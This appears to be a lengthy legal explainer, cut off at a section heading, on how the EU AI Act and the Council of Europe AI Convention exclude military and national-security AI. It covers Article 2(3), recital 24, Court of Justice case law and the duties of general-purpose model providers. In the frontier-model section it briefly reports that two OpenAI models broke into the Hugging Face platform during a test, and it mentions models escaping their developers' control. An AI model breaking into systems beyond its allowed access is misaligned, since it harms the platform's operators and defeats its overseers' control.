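# The exclusion of military and national-security AI from the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe AI Convention

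## What are the two instruments, and why is security treated separately in them?

The AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention are the best-known binding instruments on artificial intelligence. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is an EU law. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a Council of Europe treaty on how AI may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Together they cover AI in hiring, schools, banks, courts and police work, but both leave out AI for national defence and national security.

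The EU and the Council of Europe treat security separately partly because their founding treaties had already put some security matters outside their powers when they began drafting rules on AI.

### Two organisations with similar names

The European Union consists of 27 states that have given it the power to make law in certain fields. The AI Act is an EU regulation, a type of law that is directly applicable, which means companies, courts and public authorities must follow it without national parliaments having to pass their own versions first.

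The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. It was founded in 1949, exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and has 46 member states, including all 27 EU countries. It cannot legislate for its members and works mainly through treaties, which bind only those that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies in cases against governments. The Council of Europe is easily confused with the Council of the European Union, the EU body where ministers from the member states adopt laws.

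The EU itself has ratified the Convention, and under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) it will implement the Convention only through the AI Act and other EU law. Within the EU, the Convention is therefore unlikely to apply to any AI that EU law does not regulate.

### What each text requires, and of whom

The AI Act applies directly to businesses and public bodies. It covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors worldwide that bring AI to the EU, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), a law firm's guide to that year's amendments. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses it at work, as a bank does with a credit-scoring program. The duties grow with the risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, most recently systems that generate intimate images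 of people without explicit consent and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from Slovenia's communications regulator, dates these newest bans to 2 December 2026. Below the banned practices is a class of high-risk uses, which the National Law Review (2026) says includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The amendments delayed these duties for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for systems inside products will now start on 2 August 2028, as the trade federation Leaseurope (2026) reported. The Act sets separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other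 firms can build into many systems. The heaviest of these duties concern systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause.

The Convention places duties on the states that join it and on the EU. Each party must adopt or maintain measures that keep activities across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those measures must provide for transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, and for a way to complain when an AI system significantly affects someone's rights. Each party must also arrange independent oversight and consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium. These duties cover public authorities and private firms acting on their behalf. For the rest of the private sector, each party chooses its own method in a formal declaration. According to the Dutch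 Treaty Database's entries for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private firms, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The treaty's *Explanatory Report* (Council of Europe, 2024) notes that the text creates no new human rights and that a government may be able to meet its obligations with laws it already has.

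A regulator can hold a company to account for breaking the AI Act, whereas only the parties to the Convention can break it. If two parties disagree about what the Convention means, it directs them to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means.

### Two rules older than the AI texts

The EU's rule is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, one of the two treaties on which the EU is founded. Article 4 begins with the principle that member states keep any power they have not conferred on the EU. Its second paragraph, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, requires the EU to respect its members' "essential State functions", including ensuring territorial integrity, maintaining law and order, and safeguarding national security. It then adds that "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State."

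The EU's separate treatment of security rests mainly on that further sentence. Law and order is on the same list of essential functions, yet the AI Act regulates AI in law enforcement. When the EU's ministers, meeting as the Council of the European Union, approved the Convention in April 2026, they cited Article 4(2) alongside the exclusions in both texts. They concluded that the European Commission, which represents the EU at meetings of the parties, should not discuss or take any position on AI activities that protect national security. It is less clear whether Article 4(2) obliged the EU's lawmakers to leave out as much as they did, and critics of the AI Act dispute that it did.

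Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's founding treaty, its Statute, excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the organisation's scope. The *Explanatory Report* to the Convention states that the drafters adopted this wording, and adds that international law still covers AI in national defence.

The two rules differ in scope. The Statute excludes defence from the Council of Europe's work but does not mention national security, which the organisation has never treated as off limits. The *Explanatory Report* lists the European Convention on Human Rights among the treaties that include national security in their scope. Article 1(d) of the Statute therefore explains how the AI Convention treats armed forces, but not how it treats intelligence services. Negotiators had to agree on that separately. Article 4(2) mentions national security but not defence, although on most readings national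 security would include defending the country from attack.

### What the terms mean

National defence means the activities of armed forces and defence ministries. National security is a broader term for protecting the state's essential functions, and it includes the work of intelligence services, such as searching phone records for signs of a terrorist plot. Neither the AI Act nor the Convention defines national security, so a government may be able to move an activity outside their scope by describing it as national security.

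A dual-use AI system is one that serves both civilian purposes and defence or national-security purposes. For example, a tourist office can use translation software to answer letters from abroad, and an intelligence service can use the same software to translate messages it has intercepted. A rule based on purpose will treat these two uses differently.

Legal texts commonly accommodate security in two ways. An exclusion exempts an activity from all of the text's duties. A restriction clause still covers the activity but lets the state limit certain duties, provided that the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

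A speed limit illustrates the difference between an exclusion and a restriction clause. A town that wants its ambulances to get through quickly could declare that the speed limit does not apply to them, which would be an exclusion. A driver who sped home in an empty ambulance after a shift would then break no speed rule, and a court could usefully ask only whether the vehicle was an ambulance. Alternatively, the town could keep ambulances subject to the limit but allow their drivers to exceed it when a patient's life is at stake, by no more than the emergency requires, which would be a restriction clause. The driver speeding home would then break the rule, and even a driver with a patient on board might have to explain the speed afterwards.

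Human rights treaties commonly apply even to national security, but let states interfere with rights if they can justify it. The Council of Europe explains that interference to protect national security needs a basis in law and must respect the essence of the right; where the treaty so provides, it must also be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A security service that taps telephones therefore remains subject to the European Convention on Human Rights and must be able to justify the tapping. The AI Act and the AI Convention instead use exclusions for security, which remove only the duties in the text that contains them. If the same service used AI to sort the intercepted calls, it would still have any duties it has under human rights law, but not the duties specific to AI, such as testing a system before first use or documenting its risks.

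### Where the Convention stands

The AI Act has been in force since 1 August 2024, but the Convention is not in force. Signing the Convention expresses an intention to join, and a signatory consents to be bound only when it ratifies. The Convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since that requirement was met.

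On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories to the Convention. Fifteen are Council of Europe members, five are non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU. The database listed one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026 during a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova. No second ratification had been announced by early December.

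The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not towards the three, because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe. The EU's 27 member states are not joining separately for now, because the Council of the European Union reasoned that the Convention overlaps so heavily with the AI Act that the EU alone has the power to conclude it, and that only the EU should become a party. The three must therefore come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU.

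The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body that will follow up on the treaty. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join alongside the EU. This fallback probably comes too late to help, because the votes are to be negotiated as part of the Conference's rules of procedure, and the deadline for adopting those rules is twelve months after the treaty enters into force.

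The most likely candidates for ratification also seem to be in no hurry. Switzerland intends to ratify, and the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) page *Artificial intelligence* gives spring 2027 as the date for consultation on the necessary legislation. In the British House of Lords on 23 June 2026, Lord Clement-Jones asked when the United Kingdom would ratify. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answered that the Convention is flexible and creates no new human rights obligations, but gave no date (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Even if four more signatories, three of them Council of Europe members, ratified before the end of December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

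As a result, no party has yet had to defend a claim that an AI activity concerns its national security, and the Conference of the Parties has had no occasion to recommend how the Convention's exclusions should apply. The text is therefore much better evidence of what governments were willing to write down than of how they will behave under it.

### What a frontier risk limit would be

Neither instrument sets a frontier risk limit, which here means an internationally agreed ceiling on the catastrophic risk that developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time) may create. Because such risk is hard to measure, the ceiling might instead apply to capabilities used as a proxy for it, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Proposals for such a limit exist, but states have not agreed on one.

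Scope would matter more for a limit of this sort than for most of the AI Act. If an army uses an unfair program to choose among recruits, the harm falls mainly on the recruits, and civilian employers must still follow the civilian rules. A model that escapes its developers' control, or that gives an attacker the means to kill on a large scale, endangers people far outside the company or defence laboratory that built it. Excluding defence would also let a developer avoid the limit by continuing the same work under a military contract. And a government deciding whether to restrict its own companies would want to know what its rivals' armed forces were building, which a civilian-only agreement would give it no right to find out.

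Military and intelligence laboratories are the places governments least want outsiders to inspect, so demanding that an AI agreement cover them could drive away the states whose participation it needs most. Governments have already had to decide whether binding AI rules should cover their own security work, in the AI Act and in the Convention, and both times they excluded it.

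## What does the AI Act exclude, and who decides?

The AI Act does not apply to an AI system whose sole purpose is military, defence or national security. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who uses it. An army that uses software for flood relief can come under the Act, and a private company that runs cameras for an intelligence service can fall outside it. Nobody has to approve the exclusion in advance. The company that sells the system and the government that uses it judge its purpose first, and a regulator or court can only disagree afterwards.

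The exclusion is in Article 2(3), which has not changed since lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, rewriting two other paragraphs of Article 2 and adding a new one.

### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the first of the three subparagraphs in Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not "in any event" affect the member states' powers over national security. This mostly repeats Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and it would hold even if lawmakers had left it out, because a regulation cannot override the treaties. Had this subparagraph stood alone, the EU Court of Justice, which has the final say on what EU law means, would have had to decide case by case which activities belong to national security, because the subparagraph does not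 list them.

The second subparagraph contains the main exclusion. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or ...".

Without the exclusion, each of those three events would trigger duties under the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains them in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), written to help companies and authorities apply the Act's bans. A company places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system to a user for first use, or building one for one's own use. Use covers everything after that. If the exclusion covered only sales, a defence ministry that wrote its own software would therefore come under the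 Act as a provider.

The words "where and in so far" mean that the exclusion can cover one sale or use of a product but not another, so a lawyer has to assess each one separately. "With or without modification" means that the exclusion can cover an ordinary commercial product whether a ministry uses it unchanged or retrains it on its own data.

The exclusion also applies "regardless of the type of entity" carrying out the activity, so it covers private contractors. The Commission confirms in its 2025 guidelines that it covers private operators when a member state entrusts them with national security tasks. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, an article in *European Papers*, describes governments increasingly buying spyware, data-mining software and predictive tools from private firms such as Palantir. If the exclusion covered only public bodies, these firms would have duties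 under the AI Act for some of their most secret work.

A contractor for the police is in the opposite position, though the law again treats it according to the job it does for the state. The Act's list of high-risk police uses includes systems meant for use by others on behalf of the police. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May 2026, explain that an authority should not be able to avoid the high-risk rules by outsourcing the work.

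The third subparagraph deals with systems that never enter the EU market. The Act normally covers providers and users abroad if the output of their systems is used in the EU. For example, an American firm might analyse satellite images on its own servers in Virginia and send the defence ministry in Warsaw a list of vehicle positions. The Act could apply because the ministry uses the output in the EU, even though the firm has sold no system there. The third subparagraph excludes this case if the ministry uses the output only for military, defence or national security purposes.

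Neither exclusion is limited to the armed forces of member states, so read literally, they would also cover a system that a company supplies to American troops stationed in Germany. Both mention only AI systems, not general-purpose AI models.

### Recital 24 and systems that change use

Article 2(3) has no specific rule for a system that moves from an army to a police force. Lawmakers dealt with that situation in recital 24, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. The Court of Justice has long held that a recital is not binding in itself and cannot justify departing from an article, although courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording.

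*Recital 24*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives separate reasons for excluding defence and national security. For defence, lawmakers cite Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union and the special character of member states' and EU defence policy, which is subject to public international law. They call international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities. For national security, they cite each member state's sole responsibility for it, the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work, and the national rules that already apply.

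The defence justification depends on how well international law covers the system in question. International law has substantial rules that apply to a targeting system, but it provides much less protection for a soldier whom a faulty program passes over for promotion, and the exclusion may well cover that program too. The national security justification depends on each country having adequate rules of its own, but the exclusion applies whether or not a country's rules on its intelligence services deal with AI.

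According to Recital 24, a military or national security system comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for another purpose, such as civilian or humanitarian work, law enforcement or public security. Whoever uses it for the new purpose must ensure that it complies, unless it already does. The Commission adds in its 2025 guidelines that the user must check this before the new use begins.

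If a company sells a system for civilian or police work and an army or an intelligence service then uses it for its own purposes, that use falls outside the Act.

The Act covers a system sold for dual use from the start, and the provider must make it compliant. But military and intelligence customers can use it for their own purposes without taking on any duties under the Act. The European Commission's 2026 draft applies this to a system meant for both the police and an intelligence service. The system counts as high-risk, but the intelligence service has none of a deployer's duties. The service therefore gets a tested and documented product, but the Act does not require it to follow the instructions or keep a person in charge.

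Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, but the opening sentence of recital 24 omits that word and excludes systems "if, and insofar as" they serve those purposes. This makes no difference for a product sold to two kinds of customer, because the recital covers dual-use products later on. It could matter when a single use serves two purposes. For example, an interior ministry might search travel records with an AI system to find members of an armed group, partly to understand the network and partly to prosecute its members. Under Article 2(3), the Act applies because the use is not exclusively for national security. A government could answer that the recital's opening sentence excludes the use insofar as it protects national security, and that "in so far" in the article supports this reading.

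The government should probably lose that argument, since a recital cannot widen an exclusion that the article has limited. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats "exclusively" as a condition of the exclusion, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. The question matters because counter-terrorism work often serves both purposes.

### A face-recognition system in three sets of hands

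Suppose a company builds software that identifies people at a distance by comparing camera images with a database of faces, which the Act calls remote biometric identification. The company offers the software only to a member state's army, which buys it to guard bases.

At this stage the Act imposes no duties on the company or on the army as a deployer. The company does not have to assess the system's risks, write the technical documentation or make human oversight possible. The Act's bans do not apply either. One of them forbids AI systems that build face databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. The company could build the army's database that way without breaking the Act, although data protection law might still stop it.

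The company would have to comply with the Act if it also offered the system to police forces. The Commission gives a nearly identical example in its 2025 guidelines: a company that offers remote biometric identification for both law enforcement and national security is the provider of a dual-use system and must comply.

Much therefore depends on what the company writes about its own product. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as shown in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. But in the part of the 2026 draft on general principles, the European Commission warns that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the rest of the company's material promotes them. By the same reasoning, a label reading "for national security use only" should not be enough to exclude a product that the company demonstrates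 at police trade fairs.

If the army lends the system to the police for a month to investigate a murder near the base, the system comes under the Act for as long as the police use it, because they are enforcing the criminal law. The police are responsible for its compliance, and their obligations depend on how they use it.

Police who scan people's faces as they walk through a railway station are using real-time identification in a public place. The Act has banned this for law enforcement since February 2025, with exceptions for finding certain victims, preventing specific threats such as a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. The last exception can cover a search for a murder suspect, but not for an ordinary pickpocket. Even then, national law has to allow the practice, and a judge or an independent authority normally has to approve it beforehand. The police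 also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify the authorities of each use.

If the police instead search recorded footage after the event, the ban does not apply, but the system is still high-risk. From 2 December 2027, when the duties for such systems start, someone has to act as the provider, and the company never intended the system for the police. According to the Commission's summary of Article 25(1) in the 2026 draft, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. That would probably be the police, or perhaps the army if it handed the system over for this purpose. Either would then need technical documentation that the company had no duty to write, and might have to ask the company to produce it years after the sale.

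A grace period could delay this. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before a cut-off date, other units of the same type can stay in use without meeting the requirements until the design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, the delay ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest. It is unclear whether a sale to an army, which the Act did not cover at the time, would count as the first sale.

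When the police return the system and the army goes back to guarding its bases, the army's use is outside the Act again.

Finally, suppose the country's intelligence service wants to learn which suspected foreign agents are meeting at a port, so it takes over the system and hires a private security firm to run it there. Both the service and the firm are outside the Act. The Commission's 2025 guidelines give nearly the same example, in which an intelligence agency tasks a private operator with real-time identification to gather intelligence. Under the Act, the firm does not need a judge's approval, and nobody has to assess the effect on rights or register the system, even if the cameras scan the same kind of crowd that the police scanned at the station. If the police had hired the firm, the rules for the police would have applied.

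The arrangement at the port can also come back under the Act. Some intelligence services also investigate crimes, and the Commission notes in the 2026 draft that a system they use for criminal investigation may be high-risk. The same is true of a system that an intelligence service and the police develop together partly for law enforcement. A tip-off is harder to classify. If the firm happens to recognise a wanted robber and the service telephones the police, the police have acted on the system's output without running the system. If the police regularly sent the service photographs to search for, a court could reasonably conclude that the service was no longer using the system exclusively for national security.

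### Where national security ends

The result at the port holds only if we accept that the operation protects national security. The Act does not define national security, but the Court of Justice has, mainly in two judgments of 6 October 2020 on communications data (records of who contacted whom, when and from where).

*Privacy International*, named after the campaign group that brought the case, concerned a British law that let the government order telecommunications companies to pass such records in bulk to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, concerned French and Belgian laws that required companies to store the records. Governments argued that these laws protected national security, so Article 4(2) put them outside the scope of EU law.

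The Court rejected that argument. It accepted that member states define their own essential security interests, but held that a state cannot make EU law inapplicable merely by acting to protect national security. The laws in question required private companies to handle personal data, and EU privacy rules already governed how those companies did so. *Press Release No 123/20* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2020) reports that a state may not require companies to transmit or retain everyone's traffic and location data indiscriminately, whether to fight crime in general or to safeguard national security. The Court allowed an exception for retention when a state faces a serious threat to its national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The state may then order companies to keep the data for a limited time, provided that a court or an independent body can review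 the order.

The Court thus treated national security like a restriction clause. The companies stayed under EU law, and the state could limit that law's protections if it could justify doing so. But when a state's own agencies intercept communications without requiring anything of a private company, EU data protection law does not apply, and the limits come from national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

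In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court defined national security as a state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures, and the Court's main example is terrorism. The Court held that threats to national security differ in their nature, seriousness and specific circumstances from the general and permanent risk of unrest or serious crime, which is a matter of public security. A plot to bomb a parliament therefore concerns national security, while a city's long-running problem with armed robbery concerns public security, even if it kills many people.

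Under the AI Act, this distinction can determine whether any duties apply, because the Act's definition of law enforcement includes protecting the public against threats to public security. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission repeats the Court's definition and gives two examples of matters the Court has placed outside national security: road safety and the organisation or administration of justice.

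The Commission is also reluctant to let police forces rely on the exclusion. Its 2025 guidelines state that the Act always covers AI that police use to prevent, detect or investigate crime. The 2026 draft includes a police system that rates the terrorism threat in a district of government buildings as low, moderate or substantial. The Commission concludes that this system is not high-risk, but only because it does not profile individual people. It does not suggest that the system falls outside the Act because it concerns terrorism. The Commission also places the activities of Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, within the Act. The likely reason is that Article 4(2) reserves national security to the member states, and these are EU agencies.

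### Who judges the claim

The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that lawmakers ignored much of this case law. Vogiatzoglou points out that the Court exempted only purely governmental activity in 2020, whereas Article 2(3) also exempts private firms. Member states had responded to the rulings in 2021 by seeking almost the same wording for a proposed law on electronic privacy. On this view, the exclusion arguably contradicts case law that ranks above the Act.

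That may overstate the rulings. The Court prevented member states from withdrawing an activity from an EU law that covered it. It did not clearly require EU lawmakers to extend every law as far as the treaties allow, and in Article 2(3) they chose not to cover contractors. Anyone asking the Court to strike out part of the exclusion would have to show that the treaties or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights require broader coverage, which would be a harder case to win. The rulings still weaken the justification in recital 24. If EU law can regulate what private companies do for national security, Article 4(2) did not oblige lawmakers to leave contractors out of the AI Act.

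Vogiatzoglou's practical objection is stronger. A provider has to decide what a system is for before selling it, but whether a threat concerns national or public security depends on how serious and imminent it is when someone uses the system. The provider cannot know that in advance. EU law also defines public security in terms similar to those for national security, as involving genuine and serious threats to the fundamental interests of society, and terrorism and cyberattacks can fall under either heading. Intelligence services and police forces increasingly work together, so a provider may not know which rules apply even if it knows who the customer is.

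The Act has no procedure for resolving such doubts in advance. Article 2(3) does not require a government to declare that it is relying on the exclusion, give reasons or inform a regulator. National market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check products covered by the Act, supervise how providers classify their systems. But an authority is unlikely to question a system it has never heard of, and an intelligence service has good reason to keep its systems secret. Until a case reaches the Court of Justice, as Vogiatzoglou notes, the Commission and national authorities are responsible for ensuring that nobody applies the exclusion too broadly, and practice could differ considerably between countries.

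It can take many years to get a court ruling on a secret practice. The British practice at issue in *Privacy International* became public in early 2015, after the agencies had collected data in secret for years. The campaign group sued that June, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Someone whom an AI system has wrongly flagged as a foreign agent may never learn that the system exists, and so may never sue.

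Commercial incentives may do more than regulators to limit the exclusion. Intelligence services often lack the money and expertise to build AI systems alone, and a company that also wants to sell to the police must either comply with the Act or maintain a separate version for its intelligence customers. Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version would often be profitable, and suggests that the exclusion may be more of a power play than a rule that governments rely on in practice. This is plausible for standard products such as face recognition, but less so for firms that sell only to armed forces and intelligence services, or for systems that a service builds itself. Even when a product complies, the Act does not regulate how an intelligence service uses it.

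## Are the most capable models covered when armed forces use them?

A company that sells a frontier model in the EU almost certainly still has duties under the AI Act when an army becomes one of its customers. A model that a state defence laboratory builds and does not share is almost certainly outside the Act. It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a company trains for use only by a defence ministry, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems for military, defence and national security purposes but does not mention AI models.

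### The duties closest to a frontier risk limit

Most of the AI Act regulates uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Chapter V regulates general-purpose AI models themselves, and its strictest rules depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how customers use it. These rules are therefore the closest the Act comes to a frontier risk limit, although they do not cap risk or capability.

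The Act does not define "AI model". *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as a part that people cannot use directly until someone combines it with other components, such as a user interface, to make a system. For example, GPT-4 was the model inside the ChatGPT system in 2024.

Under Articles 53 and 54 of the AI Act, the provider of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these duties, unless their model poses systemic risk.

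A model has systemic risk under Article 51 if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would reach that number in about twelve days. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include later fine-tuning in the count, but not computation spent on testing the model.

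Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts. The provider may argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite crossing the threshold. It cannot avoid the classification by citing its safety measures, because the Commission treats those as part of complying with the duties. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold.

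Article 55 then adds four duties (summarised in the European Commission's *General FAQ*). The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) points out that signatories of the code may develop, sell or use a model only if its systemic risks are judged acceptable. This commitment resembles a limit on risk, but companies judge for themselves whether the risks are acceptable and can choose to comply with the Act in another way.

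The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

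The AI Office, the part of the Commission in charge of these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

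The Commission may lack the staff to use these powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, the Chinese financial outlet Yicai reported (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). This suggests that the AI Office is unlikely to hear of a similar incident on a military network at all.

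### Systems and models in Article 2

The military exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act mentions only AI systems, while two other exclusions in the same article also mention models. Paragraph 6 excludes "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 excludes research, testing and development on "AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service.

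On a literal reading, providers of models therefore keep their duties even when armed forces use the models. Three paragraphs later, lawmakers added "or AI models" when they wanted to exclude models too. The exclusion for open-source software in paragraph 12 supports this reading, because it also mentions only AI systems and clearly does not exclude open-source models. Separate articles give providers of those models partial relief, which would be unnecessary if "AI systems" already included models.

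The literal reading also fits how the model duties work. They apply to the provider from the moment it places the model on the EU market, before most customers have decided how to use it. Under Recital 97, the model rules should still apply when a model forms part of a system. The European Commission likewise treats AI agents as systems that typically contain a general-purpose model, so the rules for both apply. An army's agent could therefore be an unregulated system containing a regulated model. Modulos' *AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI* reaches this conclusion for generative AI in classified settings, although Modulos is a vendor, not a legal authority.

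The alternative is to base the exclusion on purpose, so that a model built for defence is excluded along with the system that uses it. A ministry can use a model only as part of a system, so a rule that lets the Commission test or recall the model also gives it some control over the system. The reasons lawmakers gave for the exclusion in recital 24 apply equally to models. Lawmakers may also have left models out of the exclusion by mistake. *Premier décryptage du règlement européen sur l'intelligence artificielle (AI Act)* (Ho-Dac, 2024) notes that they added general-purpose models to the Act at the end of the negotiations, under pressure from the sudden spread of generative AI.

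Governments can also cite the first subparagraph of Article 2(3), which protects their powers over national security and is not limited to AI systems. If the Commission demanded access to a model trained on an intelligence service's secrets, that service's government would surely rely on this provision.

The literal reading is still the better one. Two other paragraphs of the same article mention models, so an oversight is hard to believe. A company that sells models would also struggle to use the opening subparagraph as a general defence, especially as the case law that Verfassungsblog describes exempts only purely governmental activity from EU data protection law.

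An exclusion based on purpose is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The Act defines "intended purpose" only for AI systems, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Even if a court decided that "AI systems" included models, the word "exclusively" would limit the exclusion to models supplied only for defence or national security. The exclusion therefore would not cover an ordinary commercial model under either reading, and the readings differ only for a model made specially for the state.

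The Commission has not settled whether the most capable models are covered when armed forces use them. Its guidelines on models explain at length who counts as a provider and when a model reaches the market, without mentioning armed forces or national security. Like the Commission's other guidelines, they are not binding.

### A commercial model that a defence ministry also buys

If a company offers a model with systemic risk to the public through a chatbot, it has all the duties in Articles 53 to 55 from the chatbot's launch. Under either reading of Article 2(3), it keeps those duties when a member state's defence ministry later buys access to the model. This conclusion is about as certain as it can be before a court rules.

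Leading AI laboratories have defence contracts, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in dispute over the limits the company sets on the use of its models. The AI Act would not resolve a similar dispute between a company and a European defence ministry. It neither obliges a provider to serve an army nor restricts what the army does with the model, so the two sides would have to agree on limits in their contract. If the ministry asked for a version with weaker safeguards, however, the Act would still require the company to assess and mitigate any systemic risk this created.

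The duties may achieve less once the model is deployed inside the ministry. The company must report serious incidents, but the ministry has no duty under the Act to tell the company about them. If the model runs on a classified network, the company may never find out that it malfunctioned.

A recall would raise a similar problem. The Commission can order the company to withdraw the model, and the company can cut off customers who use it over the internet. A ministry with its own copy could probably keep using it, because its use is outside the Act. If the ministry depended on the company's servers, the government would have a serious argument under the first subparagraph of Article 2(3) that the recall interfered with national security. It is hard to predict who would win.

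### A version trained only for a defence ministry

A ministry may instead want a model trained on its manuals, intelligence reports and information about its equipment. Whether the Act applies then depends partly on who trains it.

The company might adapt its own commercial model for the ministry. The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run, before or after launch, as part of the same model's life. The ministry's version would then belong to a model already on the market, and the company would have to include it when assessing systemic risk. This is probably correct, but less certain than for the unmodified model. The Commission adopted the rule because it is hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. A government could argue that a version no civilian can buy is a separate product.

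If an American company sold a model in the EU and adapted it for the Pentagon, the rule, taken literally, would treat the Pentagon's version as part of a model that the AI Office supervises. The US government would be very unlikely to let European officials examine that version. The company could also reasonably argue that the version is irrelevant to its duties under Article 55, which concern systemic risks at EU level.

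If the ministry or a contractor further trains another company's model, the guidelines treat whoever does the training as the provider of the modified version only if the change is significant. The Commission takes this to mean using more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 operations, the contractor would have to use more than 2 × 10^25. The Commission accepts that few modifications are currently that large. Below that level, the original company remains responsible for the original model, but nobody has a model provider's duties for the changes, even if they remove the company's safeguards.

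The hardest case is a company that trains a new model from scratch and delivers it only to the ministry. A single paid delivery can be enough to place a model on the market, and the Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. On the literal reading, the company would therefore have all the duties, including notifying the Commission, giving the AI Office its technical documentation on request, and letting the Office evaluate the model. If the exclusion depends on the purpose, the company would have none of them.

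The contract could also make it unclear who the provider is. The provider is whoever places the model on the market under its own name. If the ministry commissioned the model, put its own name on it and never supplied it to anyone, the company could say that it had only built the model for the ministry. The guidelines give an example in which the customer, not the builder, is the provider, but that customer goes on to market the model. They do not explain what happens when the customer keeps it.

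The duties probably still apply here, because the wording of Article 2(3) supports this and the company is a private business selling a product. But a court could easily decide otherwise. The Commission is also unlikely to enforce the duties, since it would have to start a public conflict with a member state over a secret model while relying on a small evaluation unit and an uncertain legal case.

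### A model that never leaves a state laboratory

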